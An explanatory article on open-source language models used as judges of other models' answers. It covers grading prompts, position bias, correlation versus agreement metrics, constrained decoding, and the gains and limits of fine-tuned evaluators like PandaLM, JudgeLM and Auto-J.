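# Open-source language models as judges, and what fine-tuned evaluators gain and lose

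## What a judge is asked to do, and how its work is measured

A language model acts as a judge when it grades text that another language model wrote. The practice spread in 2023, when developers of chat assistants had far more answers to compare than people could read. A request for a travel blog post about Hawaii has no single correct answer, and older automatic measures underrate good answers that are worded differently from a reference text, because they count shared words. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

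GPT-4 was a closed model, available only through its owner. Many researchers wanted the same service from an open model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. The open models of 2023 and 2024 graded badly, partly because they did not follow the grading prompt, so researchers trained some of them further on examples of grading. The resulting judges gave readable and more accurate verdicts in the format they were trained on, but often could not switch to another format when the prompt changed. How much they gained and lost depends a good deal on what a judge is asked to do and how it is scored.

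### A grading prompt and the program behind it

MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions published by Zheng and colleagues, comes with a prompt for grading one answer at a time. The prompt first instructs the judge to act impartially and evaluate an assistant's response to a user's question. The criterion is a list of six qualities (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail), with no guidance on how to weigh them. The judge must write a short explanation, then give a score from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets. The question and the answer come at the end of the prompt, with marker lines around the answer.

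The scale is the least specified part of the prompt. The prompt doesn't describe a 3 or a 7, or even establish that 10 is the good end, so the judge has to rely on whatever its training data contained about marks. Other prompts specify more. The sample prompt in Mistral AI's *Judges*, a page of developer documentation, at least specifies that higher is better on its scale of 0 to 5. Hugging Face's *prometheus 7b v2.0*, the download page of an open judge, includes a prompt with a description of each score from 1 to 5 and a reference answer that would earn a 5. A written criterion, usually with such descriptions, is called a rubric.

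This arrangement is attractive because the criterion is ordinary text. LangChain's *SCORING_TEMPLATE* keeps the MT-Bench wording almost unchanged and leaves a blank for the criterion. Filling in "formality" or "suitability for children" in principle produces a different judge.

The judge writes prose, so a short program extracts the score for the results table. A copy of the MT-Bench program on Hugging Face looks for a number in double square brackets, then in single brackets, and records −1 if it finds neither. If the judge writes "7/10", the program records −1 even though the score is clear. If the judge leaves out the double brackets but its explanation contains a footnote marker such as "[3]", the program records a score of 3. It also doesn't check the range, so it would record a score of 47.

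### Scores, pairs, and why the order matters

The scoring scheme is the form the judgement takes. In single-answer scoring, the judge gives each answer a number separately. In pairwise comparison, it gets two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.

Pairwise comparison and single-answer scoring both have practical weaknesses, as Zheng and colleagues point out. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. Single scores can miss a small difference between two good answers, and are likely to fluctuate more than preferences when one judge model replaces another. Scores can be converted into preferences by choosing the answer with the higher score (the MT-Bench program treats a gap of 0.1 or less as a tie), but a preference alone can't be converted into a score.

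When a judge compares two answers, its choice can also depend on their order. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and chose the first, with the explanation that it was more detailed. When the researchers swapped the answers, GPT-4 chose the other one, which was now first, and gave the same reason.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested judges for position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. It used GPT-3.5 to generate two answers of similar quality to each question, then showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75.0% of cases. This test is hard because people cannot always tell such similar answers apart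 either. When the answers came from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 98.8% of cases.

To control for position bias, evaluators usually run every pair twice, once in each order, and count a win only when the same answer wins both times. A split verdict counts as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments. Assigning the order at random requires only one judgment per pair, and the advantage of being first averages out over many comparisons, though any single verdict may still be biased. Better models have not eliminated the problem; *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) still lists position bias among the known faults of judges and puts its size at 5–15%. Consistency across both orders also doesn't show that a judge is reliable, since one that always picked the longer answer would be just as consistent.

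### Prompted judges, fine-tuned evaluators, and the case for open ones

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that grades by following instructions in its prompt, with no training for the task. A fine-tuned evaluator starts as the same kind of model, but its developers train it further on thousands of grading examples, each pairing a prompt with the desired verdict. This training adjusts the model's weights so that it is more likely to give verdicts like those in the examples.

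If every training example ends in a whole number from 1 to 5, the model can learn to end its output that way regardless of the prompt. An in-domain test, which is built the same way as the training data, cannot reveal this habit because following the instructions would produce the same kind of ending. The habit can be detected only by changing the prompt to require a different one.

Researchers wanted open judges more for control than for accuracy. In *Prometheus*, which introduced an open evaluator of that name, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) put the cost of using GPT-4 to evaluate four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 test items at over $2,000. They also objected to unannounced version changes. A company can update a model without changing the product's name, after which old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. Zheng and colleagues had already warned that later versions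 of GPT-4 might not reproduce the sample verdicts they published. Model weights stored locally do not change in this way. Kim and colleagues also argued on principle that academic evaluation should not depend on a for-profit company whose model outsiders cannot inspect.

Privacy is another reason, since a hospital that runs the judge on its own machines does not have to send patients' records to an outside company.

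### Three failures that look alike in a results table

The most visible failure is the unreadable verdict, an output from which the program can't extract an allowed score or choice. Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, often answered a pairwise prompt with a sentence saying that answer A was better than answer B, which a person could understand but the program could not parse. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes the same problem in the answers of the models being tested, where a strict extraction program scored correct measurements as misses because they were in the wrong kind of bracket. Constraining the output to a fixed set of symbols prevents unreadable verdicts but not the other two failures.

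A judge can also give a readable verdict that ignores the criterion or the scale. A judge told to grade only formality may still reward the answer with better facts, and one told to score out of ten may keep scoring out of five. The extraction program won't catch the scale error, because a 4 is a valid score on either scale.

A judge can follow every instruction in the prompt and still reach the wrong verdict. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two answers to an arithmetic problem about book prices, where the correct total was $280. GPT-4 worked through the prices, reached $295 and chose the answer that said $295, giving its verdict in the correct format. Given the problem alone, it got $280, so the wrong answer had apparently influenced its arithmetic. In a small test on ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials.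 Telling it to solve the problem first cut that to 6, and supplying a reference solution that GPT-4 had produced separately cut it to 3.

These kinds of failure can overlap. The MT-Bench prompt for pairs includes an instruction not to let the order or length of the answers influence the verdict, so position bias is both an error of judgement and a failure to follow instructions. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A better extraction program recovers the Vicuna verdicts and a reference answer helps with the book prices, but neither will make a judge use the full ten-point scale.

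### Accuracy, correlation and agreement

For pairs, the natural measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the human choice. Random guessing gives 50% with two options and about 33% when a tie counts as a third option. The figure depends heavily on how ties are treated. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with experts on 85% of votes, and experts agreed with each other on 81%, after excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. With those included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%.

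The treatment of unreadable verdicts also affects a judge's reported accuracy. Suppose a judge produces 20 unreadable verdicts in 100 and gets 64 of the remaining 80 right. Its accuracy is 80% if the unreadable verdicts are dropped and 64% if they count as errors. Both figures are valid, but the first measures how often the judge's readable verdicts are right, while the second measures how often it produces a verdict that is both readable and right. If a paper reports only one of them, readers can't tell how often the judge was wrong and how often its verdict was unreadable.

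When a judge gives scores, most studies report the Pearson correlation between its scores and human ones. This measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when the two sets of scores are plotted against each other. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every point lies on a rising line, whatever its slope or intercept.

An example shows why that last clause matters. Suppose people score three answers 4, 6 and 8 out of ten. The prompt specifies a ten-point scale, but the judge still scores out of five.

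| Answer | Human score | Judge's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The human scores deviate from their average by −2, 0 and 2, and the judge's deviate from theirs by −1, 0 and 1. Pearson's formula multiplies each pair of deviations and adds the products, which gives 4. It then divides by the square root of 8 × 2 (the two sums of squared deviations), which is also 4. The correlation is therefore 1.0, even though the judge's average error is 3 points on a ten-point scale. Pearson's correlation misses this error because it removes each rater's average and spread, and the judge's scores differ from the human scores only in those two respects.

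Absolute agreement is the stricter standard and is usually measured with the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, with any difference in level between the raters counted as error. For the three answers above, the single-rater formula used in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.29. A more lenient version, for consistency, ignores a constant difference in level and gives 0.80. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing the versions together, since a consistency value above the agreement value points to a systematic bias.

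In this example, doubling the judge's scores corrects them all. Suppose instead that the judge scored answer A out of ten but B and C out of five, giving 4, 3 and 4. The average error falls to 2.3 points, but the correlation drops from 1.0 to zero. Real judges can be inconsistent in a similar way. Li and colleagues found that, on open-ended tasks, changing the scale altered a model's scores by more than simple rescaling would explain.

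If a judge puts answers in the right order but gives scores that are too high or too low overall, the error hardly matters for ranking chatbots but matters a great deal for any fixed threshold. With a pass mark of 5, the humans in the example pass two answers and the judge passes none. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports agreement on pass or fail separately from correlation. It uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. This correction can be large, since two raters who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time.

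*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used both correlation and kappa to test 54 models on the same task, checking answers against a reference. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also matched the human level of agreement on kappa, the stricter measure.

A judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two open judges score 300 answers three times each, on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275. Its average error was 27.7 points, and its scores were on average 23.0 points too high. Scores from nine human raters on the same answers correlated with each other at 0.967. Both judges were small and already old by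 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the best open models.

A low value on any of these measures does not show what caused it. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared Pearson, kappa and a related coefficient on the same judges and found that they showed broadly similar patterns but gave little insight into where the disagreement came from. Finding the cause requires checking the raw outputs, counting the blanks, listing which scores the judge used, and then changing one line of the prompt to see whether the verdicts change.

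## 2023: open chat models prompted to act as judges

In 2023 a researcher who wanted a free judge could download an open chat model and give it a grading prompt. One popular choice was Vicuna-13B, which the team behind MT-Bench had made by training Meta's LLaMA-13B (13B means 13 billion weights) on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Meta released Llama 2 Chat that summer, and Mistral AI released the smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct in the autumn. These models could hold a reasonable conversation, but they handled grading prompts badly. At least five explanations are plausible, and researchers have tested only some of them.

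### Vicuna-13B before and after training

Zheng and colleagues tested Vicuna for position bias as they had tested the closed judges, by showing it 80 pairs of similar answers in both orders. They used three prompts. The default prompt requires a choice between A, B and a tie, "rename" changes the names of the two assistants, and "score" requires a number for each answer instead of a choice. They then trained Vicuna on human votes and repeated the test with the default prompt.

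| Judge and prompt | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured first answer | Favoured second answer | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, default | 15.0% | 53.8% | 8.8% | 22.5% |
| Vicuna-13B, rename | 16.2% | 12.5% | 40.0% | 31.2% |
| Vicuna-13B, score | 11.2% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 78.8% |
| Vicuna-13B after training, default | 65.0% | 27.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% |

None of the closed judges went above 3.8% unreadable on any of these prompts.

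The untrained model's three consistency figures are all low, but for different reasons. With the default prompt, Vicuna gave readable verdicts on 62 of the 80 pairs, but only 12 of those verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped, mostly because of position bias. With the score prompt, it gave readable verdicts on just 17 pairs, of which 9 were consistent. The main problem there was clearly the format, and 17 pairs are too few to say much about the model's judgement.

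Zheng and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, their website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. They also changed its task from writing text to classifying each pair of answers as A, B or tie. Its consistency rose to 65.0%, the same as GPT-4's. On a separate set of 3,000 Arena votes, it matched the human choice 56.8% of the time with ties included and 85.5% without them, compared with 66% and 87% for GPT-4.

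Unreadable verdicts fell to zero because the trained Vicuna judge was a classifier with only three possible outputs, so the drop doesn't show that Vicuna had learned to follow a grading prompt. The trained judge could also no longer explain its verdicts or give a score. The accuracy test was in-domain, since its votes came from the same website as the training votes.

### Why the grading prompts failed

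Zheng and colleagues attribute the untrained model's errors to "weaker instruction-following capability". This is a reasonable description, but it doesn't explain why the capability was weak, which the experiment wasn't designed to test.

Training on short conversations may have contributed. Vicuna's training conversations averaged 2.9 turns, with responses of 373 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and probably contained few requests for a grade in double square brackets. Open models were also weak on follow-up questions. In LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)*, Vicuna-13B's MT-Bench score drops from 6.81 on the first turn to 5.96 on the second, while the strong closed models stay level. But MT-Bench measures how well a model answers rather than how well it judges, and one comparison is evidence against the explanation. Zheng and colleagues trained one Vicuna-7B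 on only the first turn of each conversation, which scored 6.04 on MT-Bench, and another on the full conversations, which scored 6.00. Leaving out the later turns therefore did not lower the score. The researchers didn't compare these two versions as judges, and the explanation remains a conjecture.

Another possibility is that the judge follows the wrong instruction. A grading prompt contains the user's original prompt, so if the user asked for a blog post about Hawaii, the judge may write the blog post. The layout of the MT-Bench prompt for pairs could make this more likely, because the grading instructions come before the question and two long answers. Developers evidently still worry about this, since a prompt in *RPRA* (2026) for predicting a judge's score explicitly forbids an "answer to the query itself". How often the 2023 models made this mistake is unknown. It doesn't fit Vicuna's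 best-documented error very well, because a model that writes that answer A is better than answer B is following the instruction to compare them.

By a rough estimate, a typical single-turn pair should have fitted comfortably in Vicuna's context window. Vicuna was trained on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Two answers of average length take up about 750, and the instructions and question add perhaps a few hundred more. A two-turn comparison contains four answers, or about 1,500 tokens, which leaves little room for everything else, and a long rubric would have caused similar trouble. But length can't explain the position-bias results. The default and score prompts contained the same answers and differed mainly in the form of the verdict, yet the share of unreadable outputs rose from 22.5% with the default prompt to 78.8% with the score prompt. This comparison is the closest the experiment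 comes to a controlled test of a cause, and it suggests that the required output format was responsible.

The evidence that Vicuna defaulted to one position is much stronger. It favoured the first answer in 53.8% of pairs under the default prompt, but under the rename prompt the preference reversed, and it favoured the second answer in 40.0%. Zheng and colleagues saw the same reversal in Claude-v1 and attributed it to a bias towards the name "Assistant A", which would also explain Vicuna's behaviour. Vicuna did not generally default to ties, because a judge that always declared a tie would be perfectly consistent, and Vicuna was consistent in at most 16.2% of pairs.

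Other models had problems like Vicuna's. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 models as judges, including Vicuna, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each model compared answers to 50 questions in both orders. A judge choosing at random would pick the first answer both times in a quarter of cases, so the researchers counted a model as biased if it exceeded that rate. They ran similar tests for five other biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Across all comparisons, about 40% showed signs of bias. Some models gave valid verdicts less than 80% of the time on at least two of the tests. When asked to rank four answers instead of two, most models with fewer than 40 billion weights struggled to produce a valid list, which the researchers attributed to the greater complexity of the task.

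Later open models still showed order effects. *CogBias* (2026) found that presentation order affected 56% of Llama-3.3-70B's choices and 66% of Qwen2.5-72B's on its information-processing tasks. Newer open models have since replaced both.

There is less evidence that open judges favoured a particular score. The clearest sign of something similar comes from a closed model, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. When Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) had it score the two answers in a pair separately, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, it gave both the same score about half the time. Their main experiment is relevant to the remaining explanation, that the models couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

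### LLMBar and the polished wrong answer

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers where only one answer in each pair follows the user's instruction. They wanted pairs with an objectively correct choice, because human preferences between chatbot answers are often a matter of taste. Two experts agreed on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs.

One hundred pairs form the Natural set, which the researchers selected and edited from existing collections. The other 319 form the Adversarial set, where the answer that misses the instruction tends to look better. In one pair, the instruction is to calculate the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. One answer is "96", and the other explains the general formula in full sentences but never gives a number.

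To make such pairs, Zeng and colleagues looked for a second instruction that resembled the original but differed in an important respect. They took a plain answer to the original from a weak model and a fluent answer to the second from a stronger source, which produced 134 pairs. For another 92, GPT-4 wrote the second instruction. GPT-4 also wrote deliberately unhelpful answers for 47 pairs, and the researchers constructed the last 46 by hand. They then collected eight verdicts on each candidate pair from judges based on ChatGPT, discarded the pairs for which most verdicts were correct, and checked the rest themselves.

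The simplest grading prompt was much easier to follow than the one from MT-Bench. The judge had to reply with only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)", without explaining its choice or declaring a tie, and the prompt repeated this requirement at the end. The table gives the results for two open models and GPT-4. Random guessing would score 50% in every column.

| Judge | Accuracy, Natural | Accuracy, Adversarial | Same choice in both orders, average |
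|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 77.0% | 32.6% | 75.0% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76.0% | 47.6% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 90.6% |

Llama 2 scored well below chance on the Adversarial set. On the pairs made in the same way as the cube example, it was right only 19.0% of the time, and it made the same choice in both orders for 87.3% of them. Position bias can't explain this result, because a judge that always picks the first answer is right in one order and wrong in the other, and so scores exactly 50%. Llama 2 usually chose the wrong answer in both orders, apparently because it looked better. The selection method exaggerates the effect, since the researchers kept pairs that had fooled ChatGPT and would probably fool any judge with similar preferences. The gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4 on the Natural set doesn't depend on that filter.

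Falcon probably wasn't a better judge than Llama 2, although it scored higher on the Adversarial set. Its choices depended so much on the order of the two answers that its accuracy was bound to be near 50%. When the prompt required a short explanation before the choice, Falcon chose the same answer in both orders only 12.0% of the time.

In a small extra test, Zeng and colleagues gave the judges pairs of answers to two-digit addition problems. Falcon and ChatGPT changed their choice with the order on every pair, while Llama 2 was consistent on 5.6%. GPT-4, which was better at telling the answers apart, was consistent on 61.1%. Judges may therefore favor one position when they can't tell which answer is right. If so, position bias partly reflects a lack of skill, and the problem wasn't limited to open models.

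Better prompts helped somewhat. Llama 2's accuracy on the Adversarial set rose from 32.6% to 43.4%, and GPT-4's from 73.1% to 82.8%, when the prompt included general rules, a few questions specific to the instruction and a reference answer that the judge had generated itself. Adding one or two worked examples of grading made almost no difference to Llama 2, which suggests that it needed more than a demonstration of the task.

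LLMBar also showed Llama 2 ignoring the grading criterion. In one set of pairs, the instruction deliberately asked for an unhelpful answer, and the grading prompt included a rule to prioritize how well each answer carried out the instruction. Llama 2 chose correctly in 5.9% of cases and GPT-4 in 97.5%. A judge that couldn't distinguish the two answers would have scored about 50%, so Llama 2 could clearly tell them apart but kept rewarding helpfulness when the prompt called for something else. Similarly, in early trials by Kim and colleagues, even the largest open model, with 70 billion weights, was worse than closed models at grading by custom rubrics.

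Comparing models under one fixed prompt, as *JudgeBench* (2024) also did, shows that the choice of model matters a great deal, but not which of the model's abilities matter. General quality as a chatbot is a poor guide to how well a model judges. In *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024) had small open models score answers from 1 to 5 on four criteria, with 1,000 examples for each, and compared the scores with those of GPT-4-Turbo. The correlations were 0.48 to 0.64 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and only 0.20 to 0.42 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-3.5 ranked above both on MT-Bench, yet Mistral agreed with GPT-4-Turbo more closely than GPT-3.5 did on every criterion except helpfulness.

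Random variation in scoring explained part of Llama 2's weak correlations. When Lee and colleagues averaged five scores for each answer, the correlations rose to between 0.29 and 0.52. The standard was GPT-4-Turbo, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

### Constrained decoding

Unreadable verdicts have a simple remedy that requires no training. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. Constrained decoding adds a filter before the pick. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the rule in a form that comes down to this:

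P′(token) = P(token) / Z if the token is allowed, and 0 otherwise.

Z is the total probability the model assigned to the allowed tokens. Suppose a judge must reply A, B or C (for a tie) but tends to start a sentence with "Answer", as Vicuna often did. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Next token | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.60 | 0 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 |
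| B | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| All others | 0.20 | 0 |

Here Z is 0.20, so the filter multiplies each allowed probability by five. Every possible output is now a readable verdict. A longer form, with the letter in brackets, works the same way. The filter allows only one token at each bracket, so the verdict is still decided at the letter.

The filter has not changed the odds between the verdicts, which still favor A over B by five to three. The judge is therefore as likely as before to prefer the wrong answer if B is better, and the position bias remains if A is ahead only because it came first.

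Restricting a judge's output to a list of allowed tokens doesn't help if the judge ignores the criterion or the rating scale. The right score and the wrong one are both on the list, so a judge that keeps scoring out of five on a ten-point scale and favours a 4 will still most likely give a 4.

Constrained decoding can still raise measured accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it never lowers the expected accuracy of an answer if the prompt, the required format and the preceding reasoning stay the same and the filter allows the correct answer. The filter divides the probability of the correct answer by Z at each step, and Z is never greater than one, so that probability can't fall. If B is correct in the example, the chance of a correct verdict rises from 6% to 30%. Without the filter, 30% of readable verdicts would also have been correct (0.06 out of 0.20), so the gain comes entirely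 from outputs that the grading program would otherwise have thrown away.

The condition about reasoning matters because a judge often writes an explanation before its verdict. If the filter also covers the explanation, it may block the steps that lead to the right answer, and the proof no longer applies. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that this is a particular risk for models with fewer than 3 billion weights, which may need to write out intermediate steps but have to fit them into fields designed for software. They can then give a wrong answer in a valid format. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) reports that, in a task where a model had to correct its own answers, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 38.0% under constraints. Only 23 correct answers became wrong and 11 wrong ones became correct, so the drop could be chance (p = 0.059).

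Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models, and their results suggest that much of the apparent damage earlier studies blamed on output constraints came from comparing different prompts and output formats. In one test, models had to join the last letters of several names. The models reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer from that reasoning, with or without constraints. With the same reasoning in both cases, constraints raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for the six models compared. Nguyen and colleagues also found that reasoning inside JSON, a rigid data format, can be worse than reasoning in ordinary text. This partly agrees with the earlier studies, since forcing the reasoning into a format is the risk, while constraining only the final answer seems safe.

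For a judge, this means letting it write its explanation freely and applying the filter only to the verdict. Nguyen and colleagues tested puzzles and mathematics, so extending their result to grading is an inference, though a modest one. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) uses the same two-phase arrangement to label text and points out that a model that runs out of tokens while reasoning never reaches the constrained part and leaves an empty answer. A program that grades with such a judge therefore still needs to count empty verdicts.

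Zheng and colleagues didn't test untrained Vicuna with constrained decoding, which would have separated the effect of the restricted output from the effect of the training. If a filter on the final verdict had made all 18 unreadable pairs under the default prompt consistent and left the other verdicts unchanged, Vicuna's consistency would have risen from 15.0% to at most 37.5%. The trained model reached 65.0%, so more than half of the improvement must have come from something other than readable output, most likely the 20,000 votes.

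## 2023: PandaLM, JudgeLM and Auto-J, trained on fixed prompt formats

Zheng and colleagues turned Vicuna into a classifier by training it on human votes, so it could no longer write explanations. In 2023, three other teams trained open models to grade in text. These evaluators, PandaLM, JudgeLM and Auto-J, matched human or GPT-4 verdicts much more often than open models of similar size that hadn't been trained to grade. But each was trained on only one or two prompt templates with fixed instructions.

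### From open model to evaluator

Developers start with a collection of instructions and several answers to each. A stronger model or a group of people gives verdicts on the answers. The developers then copy each example into a template, a fixed prompt with blanks for the instruction and the answers, and add the verdict in a fixed form. Finally, they train the open model to produce that verdict from the filled-in template.

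In one of PandaLM's training examples, the task is to give an example of qualitative data, and the two responses suggest customer feedback and a customer review. The template calls for an evaluation of the two responses, followed by a reference answer. PandaLM is trained to write "Tie", then a sentence explaining that both responses are correct and similar, then a reference answer about an interview transcript.

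During training, the software adjusts the weights so that each token of the recorded verdict becomes more likely. (Developers of some later evaluators used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts instead of supplying text to copy.)

In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheap way to choose training settings for chat models. They took instructions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000, and collected answers from five open models with about 7 billion weights each. GPT-3.5 judged every pair of answers in both orders, and they discarded the pairs where its verdict changed.

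Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, used GPT-4 instead, at a cost of about $4,000. They collected 105,000 questions with answers from 11 open models, and GPT-4 graded each pair twice, once with a reference answer and once without.

Auto-J was trained on far fewer examples, but its developers prepared them more carefully. In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) sorted user requests into 58 scenarios, such as planning and recipe writing, and wrote 332 criteria for them. They discarded response pairs where GPT-4's judgment differed from an existing human vote.

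| | PandaLM | JudgeLM | Auto-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-7B; also a 70B version | Vicuna 7B, 13B and 33B | Llama-2-13B-Chat |
| Training examples | 300,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 3,436 pairs, 960 single answers |
| Source of verdicts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, with pairs checked against human votes |
| Scoring scheme | Pairwise comparison | Pairwise comparison by way of two scores | Pairwise comparison and single-answer scoring |
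| Output | 1, 2 or Tie, then a reason and a reference answer | Two scores from 1 to 10, then an explanation | For pairs, the main differences and a decision; for single answers, a critique and a score from 1 to 10 |

When GPT-4 judged pairs of responses for Auto-J's training data, its prompt included the scenario's criteria, but Auto-J's training prompt left them out. Li, Sun and colleagues had included them in early trials, and the resulting models often only paraphrased them. Without them, Auto-J had to learn the criteria from GPT-4's verdicts, but it was never trained to apply criteria written in its prompt. PandaLM's template contains no criteria either, and JudgeLM's always lists the same four qualities: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.

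Developers kept using this method well after 2023. *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) describes Themis, an evaluator trained on GPT-4 verdicts in fixed templates, with scores from 1 to 5.

### How much better the trained judges were

PandaLM's test contains 999 pairs of responses labeled by humans. The 7B version of PandaLM matched the human label on 59.3% of them, GPT-3.5 on 63.0%, GPT-4 on 66.5% and the 70B version on 66.9%. The test has fewer ambiguous cases than everyday grading, because the researchers removed pairs on which their three annotators strongly disagreed.

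PandaLM outperformed models not trained as judges even when every verdict was readable. LLaMA struggled to produce the required format, so Wang, Yu and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the three possible verdicts and counted the most probable one as its choice. By this method, PandaLM-7B scored 59.3%, Vicuna-13B 35.2% and LLaMA-7B 12.1%. LLaMA's score is close to the share of pairs that were ties, 10.5%. A judge would score exactly 10.5% if it changed its choice every time the two answers were swapped and each conflict counted as a tie, so position bias probably accounts for much of LLaMA's failure.

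JudgeLM gave a pair of scores on every question, whereas Vicuna-13B without training as a judge failed to do so on 77% of them. That failure rate is close to the 78.8% that Zheng and colleagues found with their score prompt. The 33B version of JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 on 89.0% of JudgeLM's 5,000 validation pairs, compared with 73.8% for GPT-3.5.

That test was in-domain and labeled by GPT-4, JudgeLM's teacher, so it mostly measures how well JudgeLM copied GPT-4. PandaLM's test is more informative because JudgeLM had not trained on it and people had labeled it. On that test, the 7B version of JudgeLM scored 65.1% and the 33B version 75.2%, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This shows that JudgeLM could handle new questions, but it was still making pairwise comparisons in its own template, so the test didn't measure whether it could handle new instructions.

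The base model mattered at least as much as the amount of grading data. A 33B model trained on 3,500 examples agreed with GPT-4 on 85.4% of the validation pairs, while a 7B model trained on 100,000 reached 83.7%.

Auto-J faced a stricter test, which counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label with the two answers in both orders. Auto-J got 55.0% of 1,392 pairs right, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 and 29.8% for its base model, Llama-2-13B-Chat. When the answers were swapped, Auto-J kept the same verdict in 83.4% of cases, compared with 48.6% for the base model. Its scores for single answers correlated with GPT-4's at 0.57, compared with 0.16 for the base model.

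It's less clear that writing explanations made the verdicts better. A version of PandaLM trained on the labels alone fell to 47.2%, the score a program would get on that test by always choosing the second answer. But when Li, Sun and colleagues trained a version of Auto-J to give only the decision, it did as well as the full model (55.0% against 54.8%). Asking JudgeLM to explain before scoring instead of after also made almost no difference to its agreement with GPT-4, although it reduced the bias towards the first answer. Explanations help a person check the verdict, but these experiments give little reason to expect them to make verdicts more accurate.

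### What a constant template fails to teach

Training looks for weights that make this sum, called the loss, as small as possible:

Loss = −Σ log p(verdict | template, example)

The sum runs over all the training examples, and p is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded verdict. An example adds 0.22 to the loss if p is 0.8, and 0.92 if p is 0.4. The example and verdict change between terms, but the template stays the same.

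Suppose every training prompt specifies a scale of 1 to 10. One model has learned to use whatever scale the prompt specifies, while another has learned to always use 1 to 10. They give identical scores on every training example, so their losses are identical too. A new prompt then specifies a scale of 0 to 3. Quality here runs from 0 for the worst possible answer to 1 for the best, and scores are rounded to whole numbers.

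| Quality of the answer | Both models, "1 to 10" | Model that reads the scale, "0 to 3" | Model that memorised it, "0 to 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/9 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2/9 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 6/9 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

A program that checks the range will reject the 7 and the 10. It will accept the 3 given to an answer of quality 2/9, even though 3 is now the top mark.

Varying the scale during training would distinguish a model that uses the stated scale from one that ignores it. Suppose half the prompts specified 1 to 10 and the other half 0 to 3. An answer two-thirds of the way up the scale would then score 7 in one half and 2 in the other. A model that ignored the scale could at best give each score a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 each time, while a model that used the scale could get close to zero. When the template is constant, training doesn't reward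 a model for using the scale, or for using a criterion that never changes.

Auto-J can switch between comparing two answers and evaluating a single one when the prompt changes, which Li, Sun and colleagues present as a strength. This is useful, but it doesn't solve the problem of fixed prompt formats, because a model can distinguish the two templates from the number of answers without using the instructions.

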